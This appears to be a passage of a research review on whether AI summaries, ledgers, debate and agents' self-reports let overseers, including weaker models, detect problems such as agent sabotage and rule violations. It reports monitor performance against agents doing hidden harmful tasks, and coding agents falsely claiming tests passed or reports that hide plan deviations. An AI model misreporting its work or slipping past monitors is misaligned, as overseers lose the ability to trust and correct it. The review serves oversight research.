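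*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercially used scribes, which wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations. Some consultations were recordings with actors as patients, and others were scripted by the researchers. The researchers couldn't determine which product versions they were testing, but they collected the notes in June and August 2026. Claude Opus 5 searched for possible errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 itself then tried to reject each one that seemed important, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error remained after this review in 31.3% of the notes. The rate falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a hospital's records might have prevented.

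Many of the errors were serious. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible in the recording, but the note listed an allergy to aspirin, a drug the patient might have urgently needed. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Another note listed paracetamol at half the prescribed dose.

The researchers then showed how much their own result depended on the reviewer. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared four ways of judging them:

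| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject an error if there was any defence for the note | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

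So the same notes could be reported as "one in four has an error" or "nearly all do". Two clinicians checked samples without knowing the panel's decisions. They agreed with 32 of the 33 errors the panel had upheld, but also considered all 13 of the rejected ones genuine. This suggests the panel's standard for an error was stricter than a doctor's, although clinicians given a list of suspected errors may be inclined to accept them.

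The choice of standard also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this study, against 54% to 86% in earlier audits by people. The panel upheld 32% of suspected wrong doses but only 6% of suspected omissions, because a dose is either right or wrong, while the importance of a missing fact is nearly always debatable. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences between the models account for some of that range, but because the standards are so flexible, an overseer needs to know how each study counted errors before comparing their rates.

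### Hospital summaries by doctors and by AI

A discharge summary condenses a hospital stay for the doctors who take over a patient's care. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. In each pair, a doctor wrote one summary and GPT-4o, a model that has since been superseded, wrote the other from the patient's records. Two clinicians from a group of eight rated each pair without knowing which summary the doctor had written.

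The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the doctors' and the AI summaries. The AI summaries were more concise and about as correct, but less complete. The clinicians also said whether they would trust each summary in routine care. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. Neither reviewer trusted nine of the AI summaries, about 3%. The medians don't show this difference because they describe a typical summary, and the typical AI summary was good.

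Editing doesn't necessarily remove fabrications. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors edited summaries of 100 hospital stays, with three minutes for each. The AI's drafts needed less editing than drafts by doctors. Senior doctors rated the edited AI summaries as similarly or more complete, but noticed more fabrications in them, though few were severe.

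### Scientific papers

A summary can be misleading without an invented fact or an obvious gap. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied conclusions that become broader when a model summarises them. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from ten models, all now superseded. They looked for three changes:

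- The summary drops a limit on who or what the finding covers, so that a result about the patients in a trial becomes a result about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "was associated with" becomes "is associated with".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully", but the model DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

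DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. Medical experts had also summarized the full articles for other doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in the experts'. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary.

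The study probably overstates the harm, because a change of tense can be harmless and the researchers didn't assess whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions. But someone who asks what a particular study found needs to know its limits, and the summaries often left them out.

Newer models have a related problem. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers that the models could not look up, so the correct answer was generally no. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it was right 98% of the time. Two AI models classified its ordinary written answers and found that it said plainly that the question was open only 8% of the time. It usually added that earlier work had covered most of the question.

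The answers also exaggerated what the cited papers had done. The models described 43 papers as answering a question fully or almost fully, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions, so they could read the papers correctly even though their answers didn't reflect it.

This test covered answers about research literature rather than summaries of a single text, and AI models did much of the judging. But it suggests a precaution for an overseer who reads in a report that an agent "largely complied" with a rule. The overseer can ask a fresh copy of the evaluator whether the agent broke the rule, yes or no, and compare the answer with the report. Zyskind did something similar by using a fixed template to build each answer from the model's separate judgments. This raised from 8% to 95% the share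 of Astra's answers that clearly described the question as open.

### News

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest international studies of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, so the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are out of date.

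The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), such as a link to an article that didn't support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%. The assistants had to find articles as well as summarise them, so these rates include search failures and don't measure how often a model makes errors when it already has the right document.

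The results on quotations are more directly relevant, because an overseer may treat a quotation as raw evidence. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity altered one quotation and gave two others that were not in the sources it cited for them. Someone who has the source can catch this kind of fabrication with a simple text search.

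### How errors build up across layers

A long record may need more than one layer of summary. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books by condensing short passages, then condensing those summaries until only one was left. Current models can read a typical book at once, but a record as long as the 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues described may still need layers.

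There is little direct evidence on how errors build up in this process. The clearest comes from a set-up tested by Asgari and colleagues, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from a transcript and then wrote a note from the list. In 25 notes, there were 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 when GPT-4 wrote the notes straight from the transcript. Major errors rose from about one per note to almost three. The instructions also differed in other ways, so the extra step may not account for all of the increase.

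Listing facts helped a model detect omissions in the coverage check, where the list was an additional tool for examining a finished note. In GPT-4's case, however, the list replaced the transcript, so the final step couldn't recover anything the list had lost. The ledgers that Nagarajan and colleagues studied also replace the transcript, but they worked better than the transcript did. An intermediate record can therefore help or harm, depending on how well the model writes it and what the reader needs from it.

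An abstract is already a summary of a paper, and it tends to sound more confident than the paper itself. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used only one model and one publisher's journals. If the pattern is general, a model that reads only abstracts will exaggerate findings even if it summarises the abstracts perfectly.

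Longer texts may add to the problem even when they are summarized only once. Peters and Chin-Yee's results imply that the odds of a broad conclusion were nine times as high in GPT-4o's summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves, and about 24 times as high in its summaries of full articles as in the articles. For DeepSeek, the ratio rose from about 3 to 41. The abstracts and articles also differed in subject, so this is only suggestive evidence that length matters.

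### Which errors have fallen with better models

Published error rates are often out of date by the time they are cited. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of research on language models, describes how researchers test older or cheaper models and then draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the studies above, only Zyskind's and those by Fox and colleagues tested systems from 2026.

Plain errors of fact seem to have become less common. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a third of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, compared with a tenth of those by the older GPT-3.5. Between the BBC's first round of tests and its second, about six months later, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, but inaccuracy only from 31% to 25%. ChatGPT used GPT-4o both times,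 and its accuracy didn't improve. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones. There seems to have been no third round, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July.

Better instructions can help as much as a better model. Asgari and colleagues revised their instructions to GPT-4 while keeping the same version of the model, and major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10. Among other things, the new instructions told it to include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever.

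Overstatement has not followed the same trend. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the newer models generally broadened conclusions more than the older ones. Zyskind compared 22 models on the same papers and found that the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but had a larger gap between that judgment and what they wrote, with a correlation of 0.81 between capability and the size of the gap. An overseer who switches to a more capable evaluator should therefore expect fewer misread facts, but not necessarily more careful wording.

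The evidence on omissions is mixed. Current scribes still leave out allergies and diagnoses, but the studies' standards differ too much to show a trend.

### Why an average doesn't give the error rate on rare facts

An overseer looking for misconduct cares about a few unusual facts, and an average error rate reveals very little about those. Suppose the transcripts in the running example contain 100,000 facts that a ledger should include, and 50 of them are emails to outside addresses. If the ledgers omit 3% of the emails and 3% of the other facts, the overall omission rate is 3%. If they omit all the emails and 3% of the other facts, the overall rate is 3.05%, and no ordinary test would detect the difference.

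Error rates vary a great deal with the type of fact, so an overall average can be a poor guide to a particular question. In the EBU study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

Rare facts may also be harder to summarise because they are unexpected. Milne and colleagues suggest that officers under pressure favour details that fit their idea of how such a crime usually happens. Some of the scribes' errors look similar. A clinical note normally describes an examination, and two products described one even when the doctor and patient had only spoken by telephone. In another case, a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the thumb splint as the treatment. If evaluators of AI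 agents make the same kind of mistake, they will be least reliable when an agent does something unusual. None of these studies tested that directly.

To measure how often its ledgers omit outside emails, the company would need to check ledgers made from many transcripts that contain such emails. It should also vary the emails, since a summariser that reports one sent to a stranger's personal account may still miss one sent to an address that closely resembles a supplier's.

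## Experiments in which the reader sees only the summary

Comparing a summary with its source shows which facts are missing or wrong, but not whether the errors would change a decision. To test that, some researchers give one reader the summary and another the full evidence, ask both the same questions and compare how often each is right.

### The ledger experiment

In October 2026, Nagarajan and colleagues published the closest test of a weaker model's record against a stronger model's own reading. They used 900 transcripts, 300 from each of three existing collections. In SHADE-Arena, agents do tasks such as sending email, editing spreadsheets and booking travel, and in half of the chosen runs the agent also completed a hidden harmful task. In τ-bench, agents serve airline and retail customers. In τ²-bench, they give telecoms support to customers who can operate some of the tools themselves.

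Gemma 4 12B, a small model, wrote the summaries without seeing the rules. A second copy of the model read the summaries but never saw the transcripts. For comparison, the researchers gave the rule and the full transcript to the 12B model and to a larger version with 31 billion parameters.

Some of the rules forbade a single action, such as completing a purchase, and named the software tools involved. Others restated these rules in plain language, without the tool names. The rest required the reader to combine facts, for example to check whether an agent had emailed anyone the user never mentioned, or whether its payments totaled more than $100. Scripts computed the correct answers from the tools' output, so the scoring didn't depend on any model's judgment.

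Each reader gave every transcript or ledger a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the researchers measured the scores by *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen transcript that breaks the rule scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for the narrative ledger, the version in continuous prose.

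| Rules | 12B model reads ledger | 12B model reads transcript | 31B model reads transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single actions | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, plain wording | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, single actions | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| τ-bench, plain wording | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 |
| τ-bench, combined facts | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 |
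| τ²-bench, single actions | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
| τ²-bench, plain wording | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 |

The 12B model did at least as well with ledgers as with transcripts on all eight sets of rules. The improvement was statistically significant on four of them: the combined facts in SHADE-Arena, the single actions in τ-bench, and the plainly worded rules in τ-bench and τ²-bench.

The ledger reader and the 31B model performed about equally, with average AUCs of 0.897 and 0.895 over the eight sets. The 31B model was clearly better on single actions in SHADE-Arena and on combined facts in τ-bench, where it had to count orders and add up amounts. The ledger reader was clearly better on combined facts in SHADE-Arena and on plain wording in τ-bench. On the other four sets, the AUCs differed by at most 0.013.

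Each of the ledger reader's two clear wins depended heavily on a single rule. In SHADE-Arena, the rule banned emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, and the ledger reader scored 0.840 on it, compared with 0.630 for the 31B model. In τ-bench, the 31B model gave every transcript the lowest suspicion score for one plainly worded rule. Without that rule, the ledger reader's lead shrank from 0.091 to 0.027. An overseer checking for emails to unmentioned recipients should prefer the ledger, but these results are weak evidence that ledgers would beat the larger model on a new rule.

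A high AUC also doesn't mean that most flags are correct. For the combined rules in SHADE-Arena, the researchers set each reader's threshold to allow false alarms on at most 10% of compliant transcripts. The ledger reader then caught 60% of violations, the 31B model 45% and the 12B transcript reader 6%. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained violations, a reader that performed as well as the ledger reader would catch 60 of them and could raise as many as 990 false alarms, in which case only about one flag in 18 would be correct. The head of safety could use the flags to decide which transcripts to read first, but not as a substitute for reading them.

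### Why the ledger helped

Much of the ledger's advantage seems to come from having the important facts already picked out. When the researchers told the 12B model to list the relevant actions in a transcript before judging it, they no longer found a significant difference between the transcript and the ledger. But the model then had to read the whole transcript and make a new list for every rule.

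Picking out the facts in advance also made the reader less dependent on the rule's wording. Removing the tool names lowered the 12B transcript reader's AUC by 0.045 to 0.155, but changed the ledger reader's by less than 0.02. Adding the full log of the agent's actions to the ledger gave the reader strictly more information but lowered its AUC by 0.086 on the combined rules in SHADE-Arena and by 0.131 on the plainly worded rules in τ-bench.

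The ledgers also helped a model that hadn't written them. Qwen3.5-9B, which comes from a different developer, did significantly better with the same ledgers than with transcripts on two of the three sets of rules tested.

The reader's answers also depended on the rule, not just on whether the behaviour looked suspicious. The researchers reversed the correct answer in some cases by slightly changing the rule, such as by moving a spending limit from one cent above the largest purchase to one cent below it. The ledger reader got both versions right in 88% of these pairs, compared with 60% for the 12B transcript reader and 92% for the 31B model.

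The ledger's layout mattered because some layouts separated facts that belonged together. In 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, the narrative ledger recorded that detail alongside the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the structured ledger, which had seven fixed sections. One structured ledger reduced ten purchases to one line and left out the amount needed to check a spending rule. On the combined rules in SHADE-Arena, structured ledgers scored 0.705, about the same as the transcripts.

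For simple questions, the overseer may not need a model to write the record. A script that listed each tool call with its addresses, amounts and file names had the highest AUC on the single-action rules in τ-bench and τ²-bench, however the rules were worded. The τ-bench comparison unfairly favored the script, because it could read details of the agents' actions that were missing from half the transcripts the models read. But the script left out the users' messages, and on the combined rules in τ-bench it scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

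### When a ledger saves money

A ledger costs more than reading the transcript if the overseer has only one question. For a SHADE-Arena transcript, writing the ledger took about 32,000 tokens and each later check about 2,100. Each check of the full transcript took about 30,000. The ledger is cheaper when:

number of rules > cost of writing / (cost of reading the transcript − cost of reading the ledger)

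Here that is about 32,000 / 28,000, or 1.1, so the ledger starts to save tokens with the second rule. Checking eight rules takes 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without one. If the company's 10,000 transcripts were similar, checking them all against eight rules would take roughly 500 million tokens instead of 2.4 billion. The saving was smaller in τ-bench, where transcripts are shorter and seven checks used a little under half as many tokens with ledgers as without them. In τ²-bench, the ledger didn't start to save tokens until the third rule.

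These savings depend on the overseer thinking of the rules at different times. In a separate test with simulated calendar transcripts, the researchers put ten rules into a single request. Reading the transcript was then about as accurate as using a ledger and cost about the same. A company that already knows all its rules can therefore check them in one reading, while one that expects new questions after an incident has more reason to keep ledgers.

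### Where the ledger lost

The ledger did much worse on agents that operate a computer by opening files and running commands. On 159 transcripts from these agents, the 12B model scored 0.896 with the full transcript and 0.770 with the narrative ledger. Most of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which made up 14,000 to 15,000 of an average transcript's 16,800 tokens. Adding the full action log back to the ledger raised the score to 0.878 but removed nearly all the savings.

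In a compromise that used fewer tokens, the reader used the transcript only when the writer ran out of space, which happened with 9.4% of the transcripts. With a writer trained for the task, the reader scored 0.844 at an average of 4,400 tokens per check. A company could do the same by opening the transcript when the ledger is unfinished.

Ledgers also did badly on questions about what a message said. One rule forbade sending a person's private information to someone else, and another forbade transactions or data sharing that the user hadn't requested. The narrative ledger trailed the 12B transcript reader by 0.127 on questions about these rules. A ledger may record that an agent emailed a supplier but leave out that the email contained a customer's medical details.

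In τ²-bench, the ledgers often did not record whether the agent or the customer had taken an action. These omissions caused most of the ledger reader's false alarms on a rule about phone roaming. The 31B model, which read the transcripts, raised none on the same runs.

When the researchers asked whether an agent had secretly carried out sabotage, the 31B model reading transcripts was the best detector in all three collections they tried. For the head of safety, this is the most important case in which ledgers did worse. Ledgers were better suited to finding out whether an agent had done a particular thing than whether it had done anything harmful. The researchers didn't test agents that deliberately try to keep evidence out of the ledger. They advise organisations to keep the original transcripts and have a person read them before any decision with serious consequences.

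### When the summariser is stronger than the reader

An experiment from July 2026 tested almost the opposite arrangement, with a strong model summarising for a weak one. The researchers invented 48 languages, with grammar rules sampled from a database of real ones. They gave a strong model 100 translated phrases in each language and had it work out the grammar and explain it in a short summary. A weaker model then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases, without seeing the original examples. Both models had a full glossary, so the summary only needed to explain the grammar.

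Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best summaries. With a summary of about 150 tokens per language, the weak reader, Gemma 3 12B, translated 43% of the new phrases correctly. With all 100 examples instead, it translated 40%, a difference that could be chance. A summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped the same reader only about as much as 15 examples, and one by Claude Haiku 4.5 helped less than ten would. Sonnet was nearly as good as Opus at translating, with 93% against 99%, so being good at a task evidently doesn't guarantee explaining it well.

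A summary that Gemma wrote for itself was no better than the glossary alone. This seems to conflict with the ledger experiment, where a 12B model benefited from a record written by a copy of itself. The likely explanation is that the ledger's writer copies facts already in the transcript, whereas the language summariser has to discover rules that no example states. Other differences between the experiments, including the version of Gemma, may also matter. But the results suggest that an overseer should trust a weak evaluator's account of what happened more than its explanation of why.

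The weak models were better at checking translations than at producing them. They also judged translations that were either correct or used the right words but broke a grammar rule. With a summary from Opus, Gemma judged up to 77% of these correctly, better than it did with all 100 examples. No summary helped the even weaker Qwen2.5-7B translate better than it did with the glossary alone, but with a summary it judged 64% of translations correctly, against 51% with only the glossary. A good summary may therefore help a reader judge the result of a task they couldn't have done themselves.

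The best summary length also depended on the reader's task. For translation, Gemma did best with Opus's 150-token summaries, and accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when they were longer. For checking, longer summaries helped up to about 300 tokens and didn't reduce accuracy beyond that. Gemma also did better with Opus's summary than with the full list of rules the researchers had used to create the language. The researchers attributed the gain in translation to clearer wording, because a list of only the rules Opus had included didn't work as well as Opus's summary.

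The researchers then corrupted some of the examples by putting the words in the wrong order. Even when half the examples were wrong, Sonnet still stated a definite word order. Opus often declined to give one, which is safer but can still mislead. In one summary, Opus wrote that the words could come in any order, when the language had a fixed order and the evidence was contradictory. An evaluator in this position should report the contradiction, because the overseer might be able to resolve it.

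This experiment is encouraging about general patterns, such as the main lessons from a large body of research. It is less relevant to finding one stray email. All the summarisers were worse at finding rare exceptions than at finding basic rules, and they had no reason to mislead the reader.

### Quotations that a program has checked

A reader who can't see the full evidence could still see parts of it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge, either a person or a model, read the debate but not the story. Whenever a debater quoted the story, a program checked the quotation against the text and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly.

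The debates were at most 900 words long, but they helped a great deal:

| What the judge saw | Human judges correct | GPT-4 Turbo as judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models arguing for different answers | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | about 89% or more | 92.5% |

The human judges were nearly as accurate as people who had read the story, although that comparison comes from an earlier experiment. The model judge closed only about 60% of the gap.

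The quotations seem to have helped more than the arguments. When Khan and colleagues let the debaters use only quotations, the model judge was more accurate than when they could also argue. It was least accurate with arguments and no quotations, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. An older experiment with people found a similar pattern. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges a few minutes with a story and a selection of extracts. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the extracts alone, and 72% to 73% when they also had arguments for each answer. The difference was not significant, but the arguments didn't help. Judges in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) had only 90 seconds with the passage,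 and again the extracts helped but the arguments didn't.

Verified quotations can still be badly chosen. When Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong, they found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it picked poor quotations. With a single advocate, judges most often went wrong because they never got the advocate for the wrong answer to reveal the key passages. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

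Later work has narrowed the conditions under which debate helps. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges who couldn't see the source article did better with a debate than without one, but no better than judges who could read the article. On tasks with no hidden article, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The researchers also tested a setup closer to an ordinary report, in which a single adviser chose which answer to defend. Judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so an overseer can't treat a persuasive report as a sign that the evaluator is right.

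Debate may help human judges more than weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debates about little-known scientific developments and gave the judge no source text. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while one-sided advice produced no improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

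An AI judge may fail to benefit from a second opinion because it accepts the opinion without checking it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged solutions to programming and logic problems after reading a stronger model's criticism. The judge could also see the problem and the solution. Criticism helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Still, before adding a second evaluator, the company could measure whether it is better than the overseer at spotting bad runs, and whether the overseer still checks the evidence after reading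 the evaluator's report.

### People who check an agent's work

The head of safety would usually have the transcript as well as a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use both. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on an agent that searches the web and carries out tasks in a browser.

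In the first study, people worked with the agent's ordinary display, a long list of actions with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only half of the people affected noticed. One person ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two.

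The researchers then compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the steps the agent had taken, a cited text that gave the answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. But people's explanations support the result. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show a reasonable plan without revealing that the agent carried out one step badly.

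For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared it with the ordinary display. Everyone could open the record and use the web in both versions. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the checklist and 35 of 48 without it, so accuracy barely changed. They found errors faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

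The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so it showed a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. People also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The same problem occurred in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faults with no visible symptoms. They were often highly confident when they missed these faults, partly because they had run general tests that couldn't have revealed them.

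### Showing people evidence or a verdict

If a polished summary can make people overconfident, it may be better to leave out its conclusion. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People judged whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

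The study focused on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI judged only 60.5% of them correctly, and people working alone did better. The sentences are therefore a good test of whether people can use what is useful from a weaker evaluator and ignore its mistakes.

People who saw only the search results and quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, at about 85%, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people without help. Overall, accuracy improved significantly only for people who saw just the search results and quotations, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the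 assistant could be mistaken.

An average can hide this kind of harm. In *Scalable Oversight*, an earlier talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) explained that an assistant can raise people's overall accuracy while making them less accurate in the cases where it is wrong. The company should therefore test its reviewers on some reports it knows to be false and look at those results separately.

In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI alone judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and otherwise used the majority view of people given quotations. This worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly reliable guide to when it was right.

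In a later round, the reviewers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made reviewers less accurate than they were alone. A form of summary that helps new reviewers may need testing again once they have experience.

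### Matching the summary to the question and the reader

The best-supported way for the company to use a weaker evaluator is to have it write a ledger of actions, which another model checks against specific rules about those actions. Each entry should record the action, who took it, its recipient and its amount. If a rule depends on the contents of a message or file, the reader should get that message or file too. A stronger model reading the transcripts is better for an open-ended search for misconduct.

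A person reviewing flagged runs should first see the relevant passages, with a program confirming that each quotation is in the transcript. They should see the evaluator's verdict only after forming a provisional view. The evidence for this is less direct, because no one in these experiments had to decide from a ledger alone whether an agent had done something seriously wrong. Participants judged stories, factual claims and web searches, and those who reviewed agents could always open the full record.

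## Agents' reports of their own work compared with the logs

A coding agent usually finishes a task with a message about what it did, such as "Fixed the login bug and added three tests. All tests pass." This is a *self-report*, an agent's account of its own work. Developers often read it instead of the log. Other agents may depend on self-reports too, because an agent that resumes a long task in a new session has to rely on notes from earlier sessions.

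An agent reporting on its own work is well informed, because it took the actions and received the results. But it is much less independent, because graders may have rewarded it in training for work that looks finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that this is one reason agents exaggerate, though they didn't test it.

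Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because the software that runs them logs every file they open and every command they run. The agents don't write these logs, so researchers can use them to check the agents' reports.

### How much of the log reaches the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (September 2026) compared agents' self-reports and logs from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The 5,851 sessions contained 355,942 actions.

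The researchers measured omission by using a language model to split each final message into separate claims, then matching each claim to at most one action in the log. Simple rules, such as searching the log for a file name, settled 45% of the claims, and a model called the adjudicator judged nearly all the rest. The researchers counted any action without a matching claim as omitted. In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the average omission rate was 90.6%.

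To measure how much of the log a reader could recover, the researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each list by F1, which is high only if the list contains most of the real actions and few others. The average F1 was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both results depend heavily on the lengths of the sessions and reports. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them was "I updated all the tests" and truthfully described twenty edits. A reader who correctly inferred one action from each claim would score only 0.13, close to the actual median of 0.14. The study is therefore better evidence of how short the reports are than of how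 misleading they are.

Omissions from a report are also a weak predictor of whether the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened, after adjusting for session and report length.

### Whether leaving out routine actions is a fault

Leaving out routine actions is usually acceptable. An agent that reads thirty files to find one bug doesn't need to list them, and a report of all 59 actions would be as long as the log. A rate that counts every action equally can't show whether a report left out anything relevant to the overseer's question.

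Some actions belong in almost any report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting a whole folder or overwriting a project's shared history. These were only 0.3% of all actions, but they averaged about one for every five sessions with a log. Leaving one of them out of a report raises the omission rate by the same amount as leaving out one file search.

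A change of plan is often worth reporting as well, and the study suggests that reports tend to hide it. The study could compare the agent's stated plan, actions and final report in 2,327 sessions. When the agent had followed its plan, the order of actions in the report tended to match the log at least as closely as it matched the plan. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). For example, an agent that planned to edit, test and upload some code might skip the test but still describe all three steps. The measure is coarse because it compares only types of action and most reports have few claims. It also doesn't show that any particular statement was false. But an overseer who has both the plan and the log could check whether the agent took each planned step.

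### Claims that the log doesn't support

Some reports included claims with no basis in the log. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files for certain words but had not run any tests. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to add its changes to the project) but had only looked at existing records.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how common unsupported claims were, but their adjudicator failed its validation. A person checked 99 of its decisions against the logs without seeing its verdicts. The person rejected 63 of the claims, and the adjudicator had accepted 37 of those. It had also rejected 7 of the 36 claims the person accepted. The researchers published its overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, but drew no conclusions from it. The adjudicator's leniency can't explain the high omission rate, because wrongly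 matching a claim to an action lowers the measured rate.

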